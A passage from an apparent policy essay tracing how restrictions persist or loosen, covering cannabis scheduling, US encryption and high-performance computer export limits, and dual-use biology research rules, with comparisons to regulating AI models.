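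The list also omits much of the most relevant history. It has no entries for the original listings of cannabis, heroin and LSD, because Congress made them. It also leaves out petitions that the DEA refused, so it doesn't show the half-century of argument over the cannabis plant. Officials do sometimes back down, as the DEA did when it dropped seven proposed Schedule I listings in the summer of 2022, and they may find it easier to do so before a restriction starts.

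### Danger, politics or the first decision

Danger alone probably explains why most nitazenes and illicit relatives of fentanyl stay in Schedule I. It explains cannabis less well, because HHS judged cannabis less prone to abuse than the drugs in Schedule II, which include fentanyl and cocaine. Dronabinol is the same molecule that makes cannabis intoxicating, yet approved dronabinol products are in less restrictive schedules. The comparison is imperfect because cannabis contains many other compounds and is usually smoked. Still, the clearest difference was that a company had tested a standard dronabinol product and taken it to the FDA.

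Politics affected the timing much more than scientific discoveries did. Nixon had no interest in relaxing the law in 1972, and marijuana began to move toward a less restrictive schedule only after Biden asked for a review. By then, most states had legalised its medical use. When Trump supported rescheduling, Republican attorneys general and members of Congress objected, and he answered that an overwhelming majority of Americans supported the change, according to Marijuana Moment.

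Politics doesn't fully explain why the restriction lasted after presidents turned against it. Biden asked for his review in October 2022, and four years later recreational cannabis was still in Schedule I, although the next president also wanted to move it. Under Trump's order, Blanche rescheduled medical cannabis in about four months by using the treaty clause and skipping the usual findings. For recreational cannabis, the DEA had to prove its case at a hearing, and after almost eleven months it still had no recommendation. Some of the gap may be because recreational cannabis is more controversial. But Trump was pushing for both changes in the same year, so the need for proof probably contributed to the delay.

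It is harder to say what would have happened if Congress had chosen differently in 1970. The 1961 treaty required the United States to control cannabis, but the DEA now accepts that Schedule III, with an added rule on import and export permits, satisfies that requirement. If Congress had started with Schedule III, the DEA would have had to prove that cannabis belonged in Schedule I, and it might well have failed. Alcohol and tobacco suggest how much the starting point matters. Congress left both out of the Act, and nobody has ever had to show that they have a medical use.

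I think cannabis stayed listed for so long more because of the burden of proof than because of its danger, and that politics mostly decided when someone would ease that burden. But the burden kept cannabis listed only because nobody was both able and willing to pay for the proof. The makers of Marinol and Epidiolex faced a similar burden and met it because they had a product to sell.

The leading AI companies look much more like the makers of Marinol, because they have plenty of money and every reason to produce whatever evidence officials demand. If the US government restricts a class of models, these companies will probably get the restriction lifted for their own products one at a time while the class stays restricted, as happened with THC. A model with downloadable weights and no company behind it is closer to the cannabis plant. Its users might benefit a great deal if the restriction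 were lifted, but none of them would have much reason to pay for the tests.

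## Encryption export rules and the life of a fixed technical limit

Much of the fight over cannabis was about the meaning of "currently accepted medical use". A numerical limit leaves officials less room to argue about its meaning, but technology can overtake it. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* pointed out that Commerce had no agreed threshold to apply in June 2026. In the 1990s, though, the US government set numerical limits on exports of encryption, based on key length, and of fast computers, based on speed.

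### What one more bit does

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the simplest systems, the sender and receiver share one key, a string of bits that are each 0 or 1. An eavesdropper without the key can try every possible key. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each added bit doubles the work of trying them all.

Going from 40 bits to 56 means 16 doublings:

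2⁵⁶ ÷ 2⁴⁰ = 2¹⁶ = 65,536.

A computer that could try every 40-bit key in an hour would need about seven and a half years to try every 56-bit key. Encrypting with the longer key takes the sender little extra effort.

A key of fixed length becomes easier to break as computers get faster. In the 1990s computing power doubled roughly every 18 months, and each doubling weakened every key by the equivalent of one bit. A 40-bit limit set in 1992 would have had to rise to about 45 bits by 2000 to keep exported products as hard to break.

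### Forty bits for foreigners

Until the 1970s, American cryptography was largely confined to the NSA, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). When companies began to sell it, they became subject to arms export rules, because the State Department kept encryption on the US Munitions List. Reason's *Code Words* (1992) reported that the NSA used these 40-year-old regulations to block almost every export that contained encryption, even antivirus software. This first restriction set no technical limit, so a product could be blocked simply because it contained encryption.

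The 40-bit limit came later, as a concession. On 17 July 1992, the first Bush administration reached an agreement with the Software Publishers Association, whose members hoped to sell billions of dollars' worth of encryption software. Garfinkel reported in *NSA allows encryption* that the State Department would let companies export mass-market programs that used either of two named encryption methods with a short key, in practice 40 bits. Critics immediately said that 40 bits gave buyers a "false sense of security".

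Many companies then sold two versions of the same product. Packt, a publisher of programming books, describes a typical pair as a 128-bit version for Americans and a 40-bit one for everybody else. Other companies made only one version that they could export, to avoid the cost of making two. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains that this gave the government influence over what Americans could buy, although no law limited encryption inside the country. Americans likewise lost access to Fable 5 because of the June 2026 order, although its rule was about foreigners.

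In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, publicly broke a 40-bit key of the kind that protected purchases in the exported version of Netscape's web browser. It took him eight days and about 120 workstations. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke another 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 otherwise idle machines.

### Fifty-six bits, with conditions

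In late 1996 President Clinton transferred commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department. The Bureau of Export Administration (later BIS) published the details in *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996). Mass-market software with 40-bit keys could qualify for a seven-day review. Companies could also export products with 56-bit keys, the length used in the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the government had adopted for its own unclassified data in 1977.

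To get permission to export 56-bit encryption, a company had to submit a business plan for developing or selling "key recovery" products, which would let officials with legal authority read a user's data without the user's knowledge. It had to renew the permission every six months by showing that it had kept to the plan. Officials decided case by case whether to allow exports of stronger encryption without key recovery.

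Officials offered 56-bit encryption in exchange for something they wanted more, and nothing in the rule suggested that they had come to see it as harmless. A government can still use a limit to bargain after the limit's first purpose has faded. Commerce obtained a set of promises from Anthropic in a somewhat similar way in June 2026.

The 56-bit permission was also due to expire on 31 December 1998. Sunset clauses normally end restrictions, but this one would have ended a relaxation. If officials had done nothing, companies would have lost the right to sell 56-bit products to new customers without a licence.

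Key recovery failed first. New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* judges that by 1997 there was overwhelming evidence against such schemes. Then, in July 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, announced that it had built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. The machine tried about 90 billion keys a second. At that speed, trying every key would take the following times:

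| Key length | Number of keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 thousand trillion | 9 days |
| 64 bits | 18 million trillion | 6.5 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 10²⁰ years |

Later that year the administration retreated from key recovery by relaxing its export controls on 56-bit products generally, and on stronger products for buyers such as insurance companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*.

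### Sixty-four bits, then no limit

In December 1998 the US persuaded its partners in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinate their export controls, to adopt a limit of 64 bits for mass-market encryption. This loosened the rules for American companies but tightened them for some others, because the group had previously exempted all mass-market and public-domain software. Digital Data Security, a seller of encryption tools, complained about the new restriction. An American restriction had spread to countries that previously had none, as the theory of a precedent ratchet predicts, but the members dropped the 64-bit limit only two years later.

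The US government had by then stopped using key length to decide what companies could sell abroad. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), published on 14 January, let companies export encryption of any key length to any buyer outside government, except in seven countries that the US accused of supporting terrorism. They could also sell retail products to foreign governments. Most products still needed a technical review, but a company could ship 30 days after submitting a complete application unless the bureau told it otherwise. To lengthen the keys in a product the bureau had already reviewed, a company only had to send a letter certifying that it had changed nothing else.

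The 40-bit limit lasted about four years before the government offered better terms, and restrictions based on key length lasted seven and a half years. That is a long time in the software business, but by then cannabis had been in Schedule I for almost thirty years.

### Why the limit gave way

Officials offered 56 bits 14 months after Doligez broke a 40-bit key, and dropped most of the conditions within months of the DES machine. This timing suggests that the public code-breaking was decisive. Doligez can't have taught the NSA much about which keys it could break, though, and the NSA wants foreign keys to be weak because it reads foreign messages. The demonstrations instead changed the position of American salespeople, who could no longer tell a foreign bank that a 40-bit product was safe. In the earlier formula, this raised *B*, the harm to officials from a needless block, and left the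 case for blocking much as it was.

Foreign competition pushed the limit up further. By mid-1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. Clinton had exempted encryption from the foreign-availability rules, so a company could not win a licence just by showing that foreign rivals sold similar products. But companies could take that evidence to Congress, and in 1999 more than half the members of the House sponsored a bill to lift most of the controls.

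The best evidence that competition mattered comes from the Bureau of Export Administration's rules. In January 2000 the bureau acknowledged companies' fears that the European Union would let encryption move freely among its members and some other countries, and promised that American exporters would not be at a disadvantage. In October its second *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) ended the 30-day wait for exports to the EU and eight other countries.

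The export rules were also challenged in court. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and he sued after the State Department told him in 1993 that he would need an arms-export licence. The government tried to keep its rules from being treated as limits on speech. In December 1996 the bureau explained that it controlled software for its "functional capacity to encrypt information" and not for any ideas it conveyed. As a result, anyone could export a printed book of encryption source code, the form of a program that people write and read, but not the same code on a diskette.

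In May 1999 a federal appeals panel in San Francisco ruled two to one in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. That September the court withdrew the decision so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case, and the government rewrote the rules before the rehearing. Officials therefore gave way because of how the judges might rule, as no appeals court decision in Bernstein's favour was still in force.

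The January 2000 rule let programmers post freely available source code online without review if they emailed the bureau the web address. That provision addressed Bernstein's complaint almost exactly but did little for companies selling finished products. The provisions on retail software and unlimited key length addressed the companies' complaints, and Bernstein's case didn't require them. So competition and lobbying probably did most to end the limit for commercial products, while the litigation did most to end it for source code. It is hard to be more certain because the House bill, the appeals ruling and the count of foreign products all came within a few months of the White House's announcement of the new policy in September 1999.

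### The numbers that stayed on the list

The 56-bit limit is still in the regulations. According to BIS's *Key Length*, a current guidance page, an encryption product is controlled if it uses a shared key longer than 56 bits. Public-key systems, which encrypt with one key and decrypt with another, have separate limits. They need longer keys because attackers have faster methods against them than trying every key. The limit is 512 bits for the older kinds, such as RSA, and 112 bits for the newer elliptic-curve kind. A 2001 copy of the *Commerce Control List* has the same three figures.

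The figures were out of date as measures of strength even then. The DES machine had broken a 56-bit key in 1998, and in August 1999 a team of researchers factored a 512-bit number of the kind used in RSA keys. The figures have lasted because they no longer block sales. A product above the line is controlled, but most such products can be exported under a standing permission called License Exception ENC. The line once separated strong encryption from the ordinary kind. Ordinary products now use shared keys of 128 bits or more, so almost all of them are above it, and encryption below it is too weak to use.

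As technology improves, a fixed limit covers more products, and whether companies fight it can therefore depend on what it requires. If every product above the limit needs a case-by-case licence, companies lose more sales each year and have more reason to fight it. No single company loses enough to do so if those products only need a form.

Filing requirements have eased over time. BIS (2010) replaced the 30-day review of less sensitive products with an online registration and an annual report. Since March 2021, most mass-market products have no longer required the annual report either, according to Mondaq's *Export Control Reminder Encryption Reporting Deadline Is February 1 2024*. Companies that still have to file one must do so by 1 February. BIS's *Annual self-classification* adds that a company must notify BIS even if nothing has changed since the previous year.

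The review of 2000 is largely intact for more sensitive products. Under the current licence exception, BIS still requires a 30-day classification request for items such as encryption components, code-breaking tools and fast network equipment with keys above 80 bits. Exporters of some of these items must also report their sales twice a year. A coordinator at Fort Meade, the Maryland base where the NSA has its headquarters, reviews the requests and reports. The NSA, which blocked antivirus software under the old arms rules, therefore probably still sees them, though it has far less power to stop a sale.

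### Export-grade code in 2015

The weak keys also remained in software. In the 1990s, programmers built export-grade encryption into the programs that run websites so that foreign customers' browsers could connect. Hardly anyone needed it after January 2000, but many people never removed it.

In March 2015 researchers disclosed FREAK, a flaw that put encrypted web traffic at risk where servers still accepted export-grade RSA keys. *A Retrospective On The Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) reports that 36.7% of servers with browser-trusted certificates accepted such keys on 3 March 2015, 6.5% a week later and 1.8% a year after that. Logjam, a related flaw disclosed in May, affected about 8% of the million most popular web domains that used encryption. A third flaw followed in March 2016, and Threatpost traced all three to the weakened encryption that the US government had insisted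 on for export.

By 2015 no official had required export-grade keys for 15 years, yet American users were as exposed as foreign ones. The drop from 36.7% to 6.5% in one week suggests that most operators could easily remove the old code once they had a reason to look. The code had stayed in place because of neglect, and repealing a rule does not correct that.

### Limits on fast computers

Fast computers help engineers design nuclear weapons and simulate explosions, so the government restricted their export as well. It measured their speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. Exporters needed a licence for any machine above 195 MTOPS in 1992 and above 1,500 in 1994 (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*). Clinton then sorted countries into four tiers. Most of the argument was over Tier 3, which included Russia, China, India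 and Pakistan. Until 2000, its limit was lower for military buyers than for civilians.

Maibach (1999), a vice-president of Intel, told a Senate committee that the company's Pentium III chip ran at about 1,200 MTOPS, and that common chips had become five times faster since 1996. That implies about 240 MTOPS in 1996. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Revises Computer Export Control Regulations* (2000) gives a range for the Pentium III a year later, and McLoughlin and Fergusson give one for new desktop computers in 2004. The table sets these speeds beside the Tier 3 limits, all in MTOPS:

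| Limit announced | Civilian buyers | Military buyers | Ordinary chip or desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 | about 240 (1996) |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 | about 1,200 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | 930 to 2,630 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | 930 to 2,630 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | no figure |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | 6,000 to 12,000 (2004) |

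The civilian limit rose 27-fold in a little over six years. Ordinary machines became 25 to 50 times faster in about eight, so the limit stayed roughly as far ahead of them as at the start. Ordinary machines came closer to overtaking the military limit, which was still 2,000 MTOPS in the summer of 1999. The White House's *Export Controls on Computers* (1999) predicted that single chips would pass that speed by the end of the year or in early 2000.

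Congress had made the reporting threshold for computer exports harder to raise. A November 1997 law, which Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604* reproduces, required companies to notify Commerce before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. The president could raise that figure only after sending Congress a report on the availability of foreign machines, the military uses of the faster computers and the effect of those uses on national security. The change didn't require a vote in Congress, but it couldn't take effect for 180 days.

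If chips double in speed every 18 months, they get about 26% faster during a six-month wait, so a limit that was right when the president signed the report was already too low when it took effect. The White House complained about this in July 1999. In October 2000 Congress cut the wait to 60 days, during which chips would get only about 8% faster.

The delay was therefore more a nuisance than a barrier, and the required reports didn't restrain the president much either. GAO found the two reports from 2000 inadequate because they covered only some of the military uses and didn't explain how those uses would affect American security. The White House had conceded the year before that there was "no definitive line" between computers that were useful to an army and computers that weren't. Officials had stopped trying to draw one and instead set each limit just above what risky buyers could easily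 get from foreign suppliers, according to the Commerce Department report *High Performance Computers* (2002).

That is a marginal-risk test, and it depended on weak evidence about foreign suppliers. GAO reviewed the 1996 increase and found that the government had relied on a Stanford University study that lacked evidence for its claim that fast computers were uncontrollable. In testimony about the review, GAO added that American manufacturers had reported no sales lost to foreign competitors in Tier 3 countries. Officials seem to have overestimated *s*, the share of the harm that would happen anyway.

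Two years later, a different technique had made *s* high after all. Engineers were linking cheap, uncontrolled computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. Government and industry experts told GAO's auditors that MTOPS was no longer a valid measure because it did not account for clusters or new chip designs. The Wassenaar countries replaced it in December 2005. Governments that now define advanced AI models by the computing power used to train them could face the same problem.

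The computer limit for Tier 4 countries, which included Iran and North Korea, did stay fixed. It was still 6 MTOPS in 2002, when a three-year-old Pentium III was 200 times faster. Officials wanted an almost complete embargo on those countries, so they had no reason to update the limit, and American companies had few sales there to lobby for.

### Which parts lasted

The two limits moved very differently, and the choice of test is one likely reason. For encryption, Clinton's exemption left officials with something close to an absolute-capability test. They raised the limit once, in exchange for promises about key recovery, and then abandoned it. For computers, the 1997 law required the president to report on foreign availability, and the limit rose in steps. Mathematics also played a part. A faster computer is always somewhat more useful to a weapons designer, so a limit on speed can rise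 by degrees. Once keys are too long for anyone to search, a limit on key length serves no purpose, and officials had little reason to defend 80 bits after they had lost 64.

The controls on encryption and fast computers lasted longer than the specific technical limits they used. Encryption above 56 bits is still on the control list, and fast computers stayed on it after the unit for measuring their speed changed.

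Procedures were even harder to remove, at least where Congress had written them into law. In January 2001 Clinton said he favoured ending the computer controls because no meaningful standard for them remained, but the 1997 law obliged him to keep them. The House voted down a repeal by 217 to 207 in May 2003. Commerce also had to inspect exported computers after delivery. By January 2002 it had about 700 inspections outstanding, some of them for computers that were no longer fast enough to need a licence. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) still found fault with the reports Congress required, even after the unit of computer performance had changed. In June 2017 President Trump delegated the job of writing them to the Commerce Secretary, nearly twenty years after Congress had first asked for them. The encryption paperwork, which Commerce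 could change by itself, shrank much faster.

The biggest change was that the burden shifted from exporters to officials. In the early 1990s a company could not export strong encryption unless it persuaded officials to grant a licence. Since 2000 it has been able to ship most products if officials raise no objection within 30 days, although BIS can pause that period to ask for more information. Under the 1997 law, a computer exporter could go ahead if no department objected within ten days. Official delay therefore helped exporters, whereas in the cannabis case it had helped keep the restriction in place.

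## Dual-use biology and the reach of the first alarming case

Export officials could count the bits in an encryption key, but there is no agreed unit for the danger of a biology experiment. American regulators have mostly written lists of pathogens and of kinds of experiment instead. People writing such lists naturally start with whatever has just alarmed them, so the first alarming case might determine what officials oversee for decades.

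Dual-use research is work done for a good purpose that someone could also misuse. A study of how a germ resists a drug can help doctors choose a treatment but might also help someone plan an attack. Almost any research on infectious disease fits that description, so officials use a narrower term, "dual-use research of concern". The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) limits the term to work whose results people could directly misapply to pose a significant threat with broad consequences.

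### Asilomar and the rules that loosened

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, planned to put genes from a monkey tumour virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and Berg put the experiment off. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to hold off on the riskiest work until they understood the hazards.

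About 150 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions that rose with the estimated risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of American biomedical research, turned this agreement into guidelines in June 1976. It banned several kinds of experiment and sorted the rest into four levels of laboratory containment. Scientists who broke the rules could lose their grants.

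NIH began to loosen the guidelines within three years. At the end of 1978 it exempted some experiments and lowered the containment level for many others, and it loosened the guidelines further in 1980 and 1982. By then most recombinant DNA work needed only ordinary laboratory precautions.

New evidence was one reason. In 1977 specialists meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the weakened bacteria used in most of these experiments were very unlikely to turn into an epidemic germ. NIH also paid for tests of the outcome people feared, and the altered bacteria proved far less dangerous than the virus whose genes they carried. Scientists could gather such evidence because the 1976 guidelines let most experiments go ahead in secure laboratories, whereas Schedule I made it hard for cannabis researchers to do the same.

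NIH also had a committee that could consider the evidence. Its advisory committee on recombinant DNA, set up in 1974, kept meeting after the guidelines came out, so a scientist who thought a rule too strict could propose a change. NIH could then make the change itself, because the rules were guidelines, not a statute. Congress passed none of the more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA that its members introduced in 1977 and 1978. Cambridge, Massachusetts, did pass a law in 1977, and the city still requires laboratories to get a permit for this work.

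The rules probably loosened partly because the people they restricted wanted them loosened. Many of the committee's members were biologists, and by 1978 new companies were trying to make insulin with the technique. But the same scientists had asked for the restrictions, and they would have found it much harder to lift them if someone had fallen ill.

The guidelines remain in force, and institutions that take NIH money still need a local biosafety committee to oversee recombinant DNA research. In August 2026 NIH proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy that would extend their scope "to all biohazards while removing red tape for low-risk research" (*Request for Comment*, 2026). The capability limits of 1976 ended within a few years, but the committees have lasted half a century and may soon have more to review.

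### The H5N1 papers

The next big alarm was over two papers on H5N1, a bird flu that rarely infects people but has killed about half of those known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. In the autumn of 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government, reviewed both papers before publication.

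In December the board recommended publishing the conclusions but omitting details that could help someone repeat the work. It had never advised withholding part of a paper before, and in 2005 it had supported publication of research on the reconstructed 1918 flu virus. The advice was not binding, but NIH, which had funded both studies, agreed with it, and the journals *Science* and *Nature* held the papers back, according to *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, an article from the University of Minnesota news service CIDRAP. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day moratorium on such experiments that ended up lasting a year.

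The board reversed its advice after about three months. On 30 March, after reading revised versions and hearing from the two scientists, the members voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper, once he had clarified some points.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains why the board's members disagreed. The majority thought the revised papers wouldn't help anyone do harm in the near term. They also thought the findings could help health agencies watch for dangerous strains, and that other countries might stop sharing information if the United States seemed to be hiding some. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would still directly help an attacker. They doubted that health agencies could use the results soon, because surveillance was too slow to catch a fast-spreading flu before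 it was everywhere. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* reports that Kawaoka attributed the board's reversal to a better understanding of what the work meant for public health.

Redaction also caused a practical problem, because health officials in countries with H5N1 needed the missing details and nobody had a lawful, secure way to give them only to those officials. The board was still asking for such a method in March. A journal can't easily restrict a paper to certain readers, whereas Anthropic could limit access to approved organisations when it reopened Mythos 5 in June 2026.

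### What the 2012 list took from the case

The government issued its first general policy on dual-use research on 29 March 2012, the day before the votes. An agency had to review a project in detail if it met two conditions. The project had to involve one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins, and researchers had to expect at least one of seven effects:

- making the agent more harmful
- defeating immunity or a vaccine
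- making the agent resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating a listed agent that had died out.

That gives at most 15 × 7, or 105, combinations of agent and effect. If a project matched one of them and met the definition of concern, the agency and the researcher had to agree on a plan to reduce the risk, for example by redesigning the study or tightening security. If that wasn't enough, the agency could classify the work, stop funding it or ask for voluntary redaction, as the board had advised in December 2011.

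The flu papers hurried the policy along. The board wrote that the policy reflected "the urgency of the recent deliberations". An NIH official used H5N1 as the case study when explaining the new rules to universities that June, in slides titled *Dual Use Research of Concern* (Patterson, 2012). The papers had much less influence on the policy's contents. Only two of the 15 agents were flu viruses. The other 13 were the ones that regulators were about to place in the top security tier of an older list of possible bioterror weapons. The seven effects closely resembled seven "experiments of concern" that a National Research Council committee had described in 2004.

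Officials under pressure had drawn on existing lists, and the resulting list had gaps they would not have found by considering either the old fears or the new one. The list contained no coronavirus, although SARS had killed almost 800 people in 2003. Another deadly coronavirus, MERS, appeared in Saudi Arabia within months of the policy. In 2013 a new bird flu, H7N9, began killing people in China, but the policy didn't cover it because the list included only "highly pathogenic" bird flu, and H7N9 was then mild in birds. NIH knew the list was incomplete, and its guidance page for its own scientists, *Dual-Use Research*, warned that work on an unlisted agent could still raise dual-use concerns.

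A separate health department rule stayed much closer to the triggering case. From February 2013, the department required a special review before funding any work likely to make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals. It added H7N9 that August, after the H7N9 outbreak had begun.

In September 2014, the White House's *Strengthening Safety and Security across the U.S. Life Sciences Research Enterprise* announced a policy that made universities and other research institutions responsible for identifying dual-use work. The policy kept the same 15 agents and seven effects. Nobody added MERS, and the list of agents didn't change until a new policy replaced it in 2025.

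### A pause that stopped 21 projects

In the summer of 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have been exposed to live anthrax, and the agency disclosed that it had shipped a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Workers also found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. These were failures of routine handling, and none involved gain-of-function research, a term people had come to use for experiments to make a pathogen more dangerous.

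The White House nevertheless paused funding in October for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS. The accidents made officials worry about leaks in general, and they already knew from the ferret experiments which leak to fear most. Here the government does seem to have based its restrictions on the first alarming case, adding the two coronaviruses.

According to Francis Collins, then NIH director, the pause halted 21 projects, and NIH later made exceptions for ten of them, five on flu and five on MERS. Officials could exempt work that was urgently needed for public health or national security. While the other projects waited, the government commissioned a long study of risks and benefits, which the advisory board used to recommend a new system in 2016. This is roughly how a pause should work under the theory of option value, though this one took three years.

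The health department ended the pause in December 2017 with a framework that did not list specific pathogens. It required NIH to send a project to a department-level panel before funding it if the work was likely to create or use an enhanced version of a pathogen that would probably spread uncontrollably among people and make them seriously ill. By early 2023 the panel had reviewed only three projects, two of them by the groups of Kawaoka and Fouchier.

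Perhaps very few scientists propose such work. But NIH decided which projects the panel would see, and it had an interest in funding them. It had also paid for experiments on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology through an American non-profit group. NIH decided that the panel didn't need to review these because nobody had shown that the viruses could infect people. It maintains that they were too distantly related to the virus behind Covid-19 to have become it. Even so, the case showed a weakness in the framework, which is that reviewers who consider only viruses already known to threaten people will keep seeing familiar ones such as H5N1 and miss those that nobody understands yet. In 2023 the advisory board recommended a broader definition.

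### From review to prohibition

The Biden administration issued that broader policy in May 2024 and gave institutions a year to prepare. It merged the review of listed agents with the review of possible pandemic pathogens. COGR, an association of research universities, complained that the policy "vastly expands" the agents and experiments that need review. The policy took effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14292, which told officials to revise or replace it. In its *Implementation Update* of 7 May, NIH withdrew its instructions for applying the policy and stopped accepting applications for "dangerous gain-of-function research".

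In June NIH went further, according to the notice the University of Maine passed on to its researchers. It would end its support for such work in countries of concern or countries with weak oversight, and suspend the rest at least until a new policy was in place. Trump had given officials 120 days to write the policy. They took more than 14 months, and the suspensions stayed in force throughout.

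According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese business-news site 虎嗅网, 40 projects were suspended in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly, is treatable, and was never among the 15 agents. Its researchers may have had their projects suspended because they study drug resistance, one of the seven effects.

The new policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. The government presents it as a move away from lists. It drops the list of agents and applies to anything from a virus to a toxin that can cause harm, but it keeps all seven effects from the 2012 policy, nearly word for word. One change is that the effect on immunity no longer has an exception for work with a clinical or agricultural justification.

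| Rule | Pathogens covered | Consequence for a project |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 policy | 15 listed agents | Review and a plan to reduce risk |
| October 2014 pause | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | No funds unless exempted |
| December 2017 framework | Likely pandemic pathogens | Review by a department panel |
| May 2024 policy | A much longer list, and likely pandemic pathogens | Review by institution and agency |
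| July 2026 policy | Any harmful biological agent | No federal funds |

In 2012, if a study matched one of the seven effects, an agency and the scientist began discussing it. The 2026 policy bars federal funding for a study that aims at one of these effects, or runs a substantial risk of causing it, if the study "could result in significant negative societal consequences". A new independent body reviews studies that might fall under the ban, to make sure that they don't. The NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the ban the first explicit prohibition of its kind.

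Responsibility for identifying risky research has also shifted to scientists and universities. Under the 2012 policy, agencies had to search their own projects for problems. Now the lead scientist must declare in writing whether a proposal falls under the policy, and the university must certify that the proposal is accurate. When scientists declare that their studies raise no concern, the review body may audit up to a quarter of those declarations. A scientist or university can lose federal life-science funds for up to five years over a false declaration, and the same penalty can apply to someone who honestly fails to recognise that a study has become dangerous. A cautious university will therefore probably send doubtful cases to review or drop them.

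Scientists can't easily tell which cases are doubtful. The policy says in a footnote that the benefits of work on vaccines and treatments "should be weighed" against the harm, but not how to weigh them. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford who has long wanted stricter oversight, told reporters that the policy could turn out too loose or too strict, depending on how officials apply it. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought it was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology argued in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should pay for safer laboratories and training instead of risking a ban on useful work. The health department's preparedness office, ASPR, disagrees. Its *United States Government Policy for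 Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes the old policies as complex and subjective and the new one as a single clear standard that doesn't prohibit essential medical products.

The suspensions of 2025 continue until the agencies issue detailed guidance and set up the review body. The policy gives them 120 days for guidance in one passage and 180 in another, so the deadline is either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. In the second half of November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, still described the flagged NIH projects as paused. As with cannabis, official delay keeps the restriction in place, and the waiting scientists can do nothing to end it.

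### A list with a regular way off

The government also keeps a separate list of "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that laboratories may hold only if they register and their staff pass security checks. Congress expanded these controls in 2002, after someone mailed anthrax to journalists and senators, and ordered regulators to review the list every two years. The dual-use policies of 2012 and 2014 had no such deadline. Officials left coronaviruses off the dual-use list in March 2012, but regulators added SARS to the select agents that October.

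Regulators also remove agents from the select agent list. In March 2020 the Agriculture Department asked for comments on removing seven, and in January 2025 it and the health department removed five of them. APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002; Biennial Review and Republication* (2024) explains the decisions. Three of the five were species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect cattle, pigs and goats and sometimes people. The American biological weapons programme, which President Nixon ended in 1969, had worked on *Brucella*, but regulators now thought terrorists were unlikely to use it. Antibiotics cure most human cases, and the security rules had been delaying research on better vaccines for animals.

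Fifty-five comments, many from ranchers' groups, researchers and state vets, supported removing at least one *Brucella* species, and only two opposed it. Such pressure can loosen almost any rule, so the maize pathogen *Peronosclerospora philippinensis* is a more informative case. It attracted a single comment and still came off the list. Nobody had to petition or sue, because regulators were legally required to review every entry, as they never were for the cannabis plant.

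For agents that threaten crops and livestock, the law also requires officials to consider how harmful the agent is and whether treatments exist. Since 2018 they have also had to consider whether listing the agent would hold back research on the disease, and whether that loss would substantially outweigh the risk of leaving it unlisted. In terms of the earlier formula, Congress required them to count the harm from a needless block even when nobody complains about it.

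Removal is easier for officials to defend because some oversight remains. Laboratories should still handle *Brucella* at the second-highest level of containment, and vets must still report outbreaks. The review can also tighten controls, as it did in the same round by moving Nipah virus, which kills many of the people it infects, into the top security tier.

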